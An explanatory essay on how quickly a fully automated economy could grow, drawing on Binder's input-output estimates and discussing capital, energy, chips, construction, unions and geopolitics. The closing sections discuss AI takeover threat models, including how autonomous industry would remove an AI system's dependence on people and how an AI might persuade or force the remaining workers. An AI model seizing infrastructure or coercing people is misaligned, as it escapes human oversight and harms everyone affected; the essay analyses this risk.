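Here x lists the output of every industry. For each unit of output, A gives the materials an industry uses up, D the equipment it wears out, and K the equipment it needs. The solution is the growth rate g at which all industries can expand together with no output left over.

Binder applies this method to 2017 American data on 402 industries and finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year. A technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), uses the 398 industries whose purchases and products the official tables classify in the same way. It assumes that robots and AI replace every worker and that production methods otherwise stay the same.

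| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour, factories as busy as today | 14 months |
| Robots and computing at their estimated cost | 15 months |
| The same, with factories running as in a national emergency | 11 months |
| The same, with dearer mining and delays in construction | 14 months |
| The same, with part of the output going to consumers | 26 months |

The result depends more on the price of the machines than on the choice of the United States. Binder finds similar growth rates for other rich countries, using coarser data. Binder's article for a general audience says that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly, but in the technical version this increase raises the doubling time from 15 months to just over two years. Growth would still be very fast, but significantly slower.

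Production methods would probably also become more labour-intensive, reversing decades in which manufacturers bought more equipment to save labour. When robot labour is cheap and equipment is what limits growth, a 1947-style steel mill, with robots in fifty jobs and little other machinery, could be a better investment than a 2017-style mill with five jobs and a lot of machinery. *Part 3* puts the doubling time at four to eight months with such older methods, cheaper equipment and no offices, though some of those savings are much less certain than others.

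### A slow start

An economy has to make a lot of machinery before it can grow this fast, and today's rich economies mostly make other things. Suppose the small economy above has 150 machines, with 105 making shirts and 45 in machine shops and steelworks. Those 45 make 30 machines a year, of which 15 replace worn-out ones. If shirt production stays constant and every extra machine goes into making more machines, the total takes more than three years to double. The next doubling takes 21 months, because by then most of the machines are making other machines.

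*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026) models growth in 71 groups of American industries while keeping consumption at or above its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles in months because it starts small. Energy production takes much longer to double because it is already large and its equipment is expensive. If the economy invests half of its output and new equipment takes six months to come into use, energy production doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. In a version without such delays, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year.

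These years begin only when machines can do every job. The model has a planner who directs all investment towards growth from the first day, whereas real investors would argue, wait and make mistakes. But an economy close to full automation would probably already have many more robots and power stations than the American economy had in 2017.

### Capital, interest rates and customers

Automated factories need funding before they earn anything. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) points out that workers' savings help to finance investment, so automation can reduce its own funding by cutting wages. The paper defines "breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of capital and AI labour can pay for further automation without workers' savings.

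Suppose workers earn $60 of every $100 of income and save 10%, owners earn $40 and save 30%, and continuing to automate costs $15. Owners save only $12, so the other $3 has to come from the workers' $6 of savings. If automation moves $20 of income from workers to owners, owners save $18 and can pay the $15 themselves. But if the next stage costs $25, total savings of $22 ($18 from owners and $4 from workers) are not enough, and automation has to slow down.

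A shortage of capital would delay growth more than prevent it. *Part 2* includes a simple calculation in which investors put part of a country's income into a self-reproducing automated sector. If they invest 13% of national income, about the share the United States now spends on physical capital, total output doubles in about five years, compared with about twelve years if they invest only 0.1%.

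High interest rates could be a more serious problem for ordinary manufacturers. When investors can earn 60% a year by building robot factories, they will not lend to a packaging firm at 10%. At 60% interest, the break-even wage for the robot in the earlier example rises from $16.40 to about $29.70 an hour, so a firm paying $25 would keep its workers. Robots would go first to whoever earned most from them, probably makers of machinery, and many other factories might have to wait until the boom passed.

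Lower wages could also leave factories without customers, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas fear. In the comments on *Part 1*, one reader asks who would buy a car every other day. Another replies that owners could keep building without consumers, for instance in an arms race. Binder adds that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

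That measures what people would like to have, but people without wages or other income cannot buy it. Demand for consumer goods would depend on who owned the machines and how much governments redistributed. If owners and governments also decided that they had enough factories, growth would stop well short of the maximum. Weak demand could therefore prevent an industrial explosion (rapid, compounding growth of physical production), although it would not stop individual firms from replacing workers. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thinks Binder has shown that such an explosion is possible but not how likely it is.

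### Electricity, chips, metals and building time

The robots themselves would not use much electricity. *Part 1* assumes about 1 kilowatt each, so 100 million of them would need 100 gigawatts, roughly a fifth of what the United States uses on average. Making metals, machines and more power stations would take much more. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and expects a switch to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power to bring the doubling time closer to two years than one. Energy constraints would therefore slow growth considerably, but there is no obvious point at which they would stop it.

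Chips are harder to judge. *Part 1* relies on an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. By that estimate, one server, which costs about $425,000 including its share of the data centre, replaces 130 workers, at about $3,300 per worker. But the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. If AI needed 100 times as much computing, the cost would be about $330,000 per worker, which hardly any factory could afford.

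Even if the chips were affordable, factories might not be able to make enough of them. A commenter on *Part 1* thinks it plausible that advanced chip production would hold back the whole economy, because it is extremely complex and slow to expand. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the equipment needed and that expanding chip output could make up for long lead times, but acknowledges not having studied the problem in detail. The industry data also group the most advanced chips with simpler ones, which could hide a shortage. Chips could well delay the shift by several years, but falling computing costs make them less likely to prevent it.

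Metals look like a smaller obstacle. Of the common metals, copper is the hardest to supply. Miners now dig ore that is about 0.5% copper, and an economy five times as large would have to use ore of about 0.25%, which requires twice as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. Manufacturers could replace much of the copper with aluminium, which is abundant. Mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's data, so even large increases in its cost have little effect on growth.

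Construction time sets a firmer limit, because equipment produces nothing until the building around it is ready. If equipment could reproduce itself at a rate r with no waiting, and each addition takes T years to come into use, the growth rate g is the solution of

g = r × e^(−g × T)

With r at 80% a year and no construction delay, the economy doubles in ten months. A two-year delay cuts the growth rate to about 38% and raises the doubling time to 22 months. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one or two years.

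Recent American experience shows that factory construction is slow but can expand quickly. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Private fixed investment* (2026) records $219 billion of spending on factory buildings in 2025. Doubling the value of manufacturing's fixed assets in two years would take more than ten times that amount each year, though much of it would go on machines. Yet spending on factory buildings nearly tripled between 2021 and 2024, from $82 billion to $235 billion, without robot builders. Inflation accounted for some of the increase, and government subsidies for chip plants helped. Long building times would slow growth at every stage without stopping it.

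### Slow adoption

Physical work could also take far longer to automate than office work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* gives an example in which computers take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. The gap is so long mostly because the example assumes that physical work takes ten million times as much computing as cognitive work, and that the supply of computing grows by about 22% a year. If the supply doubled every year, physical work would follow about 23 years after cognitive work instead of 80.

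Binder treats slow adoption as a delay of a few years, which matters little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Firms might also adopt AI workers faster than earlier machines because they could assign tasks to AI much as they do to new employees. That is plausible for software, but AT&T took almost sixty years to replace its operators with machines that already worked. For factories, the delay could be decades if each plant has to be redesigned, but much shorter if robots can work in existing plants.

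Great changes would still be possible even with a long delay. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* rejects forecasts of explosive growth but expects AI to sharply speed up scientific and technological progress.

### Unions and governments

Hyundai's union started negotiating before the robots arrived. *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026) reported in June that the union was prepared to threaten a strike to win job protection against Atlas, the humanoid robot made by Hyundai's subsidiary Boston Dynamics. *A South Korean Labor Union Is in Revolt Over Robots* (Pearl, 2026) describes the union as assuming that the robots will come and wanting a deal that limits the harm to workers.

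Hyundai played down the connection between its humanoid robots and its striking workers. It said that the union's demands concerned pay and working conditions, and that the first robots would go to an American plant (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*). Hyundai is already training the robots at its Georgia plant, in a centre built to resemble a car factory (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*).

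Such a deal slows automation without blocking it. Suppose Hyundai guaranteed every worker's job until retirement and 4% of the workforce retired each year. Robots could fill those jobs as they opened up, replacing the whole workforce in 25 years without any dismissals. An older workforce would retire faster, so unions in a country that is running out of workers have less reason to resist. Meanwhile, Hyundai can introduce the robots in Georgia first.

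China's government is pushing for faster automation. Its plan for 2026–2030 names embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines) as an industry to develop. In January 2026 the industry ministry and other agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing. It calls for 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 model applications by 2027. A fully staffed factory can count towards these targets, so the targets do not commit China to factories without people. But they make China much less likely to join an agreement to hold back automation.

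Binder argues that no government could stop the shift alone, because factories would move to places that allowed them and those places would become far richer. If the United States banned the machines and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if the two agreed on a ban, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI.

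Binder says an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, but this probably underestimates what a few governments could do. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that print them. Countries that controlled those companies could delay everyone else for years, as long as they agreed with each other and no one else caught up. Government policy is therefore one of the few obstacles that could prevent the shift, but only if countries kept cooperating, which would become harder as the rewards for breaking the agreement grew.

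### Power without a workforce

Armies depend on industry, which has always needed people. Binder expects an automated economy to let a small country produce more weapons than a much more populous one, with no defence workers and fewer soldiers. If output doubles every year, a country that starts two years ahead of its rival produces four times as much. Forethought also thinks a leader in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive military advantage.

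The leader in AI might not be the leader in industry. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between two of its researchers, raises the possibility of authoritarian governments losing the race to AGI but still winning the industrial one. They could, for example, force their economies to invest more and override local objections to mines and power lines. But a government that already had AGI would get years of practice with it and could refuse to sell it.

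Automation could also change how governments treat their own citizens. People have had some power over their rulers because rulers needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. Binder fears that full automation would make every state like a petrostate, whose rulers can ignore the public because they live on oil money. Norway has remained a democracy despite enormous oil revenues, but it was already one when it found oil. This suggests that countries would be safer if their institutions were strong before full automation.

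AI systems depend on people in a similar way for electricity, repairs and new chips, so an AI that got rid of people today would soon stop working. Forethought notes that many of the ways AI could overthrow humanity involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure, and that a faster industrial explosion would therefore make a takeover possible sooner. Autonomous industry would remove a practical obstacle to an AI system acting against people, though it would not give the system a reason to do so.

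The few workers left in near-autonomous factories would matter differently to a government than to an AI system. If people still did one factory job in twenty, the United States would need about 630,000 factory workers instead of 12.6 million. A government could pay that many people well enough to keep them loyal and worry less about everyone else, so most citizens could lose their leverage over the government long before factories were fully autonomous. An AI system would still need those 630,000 people and would have to persuade or force them to keep working.
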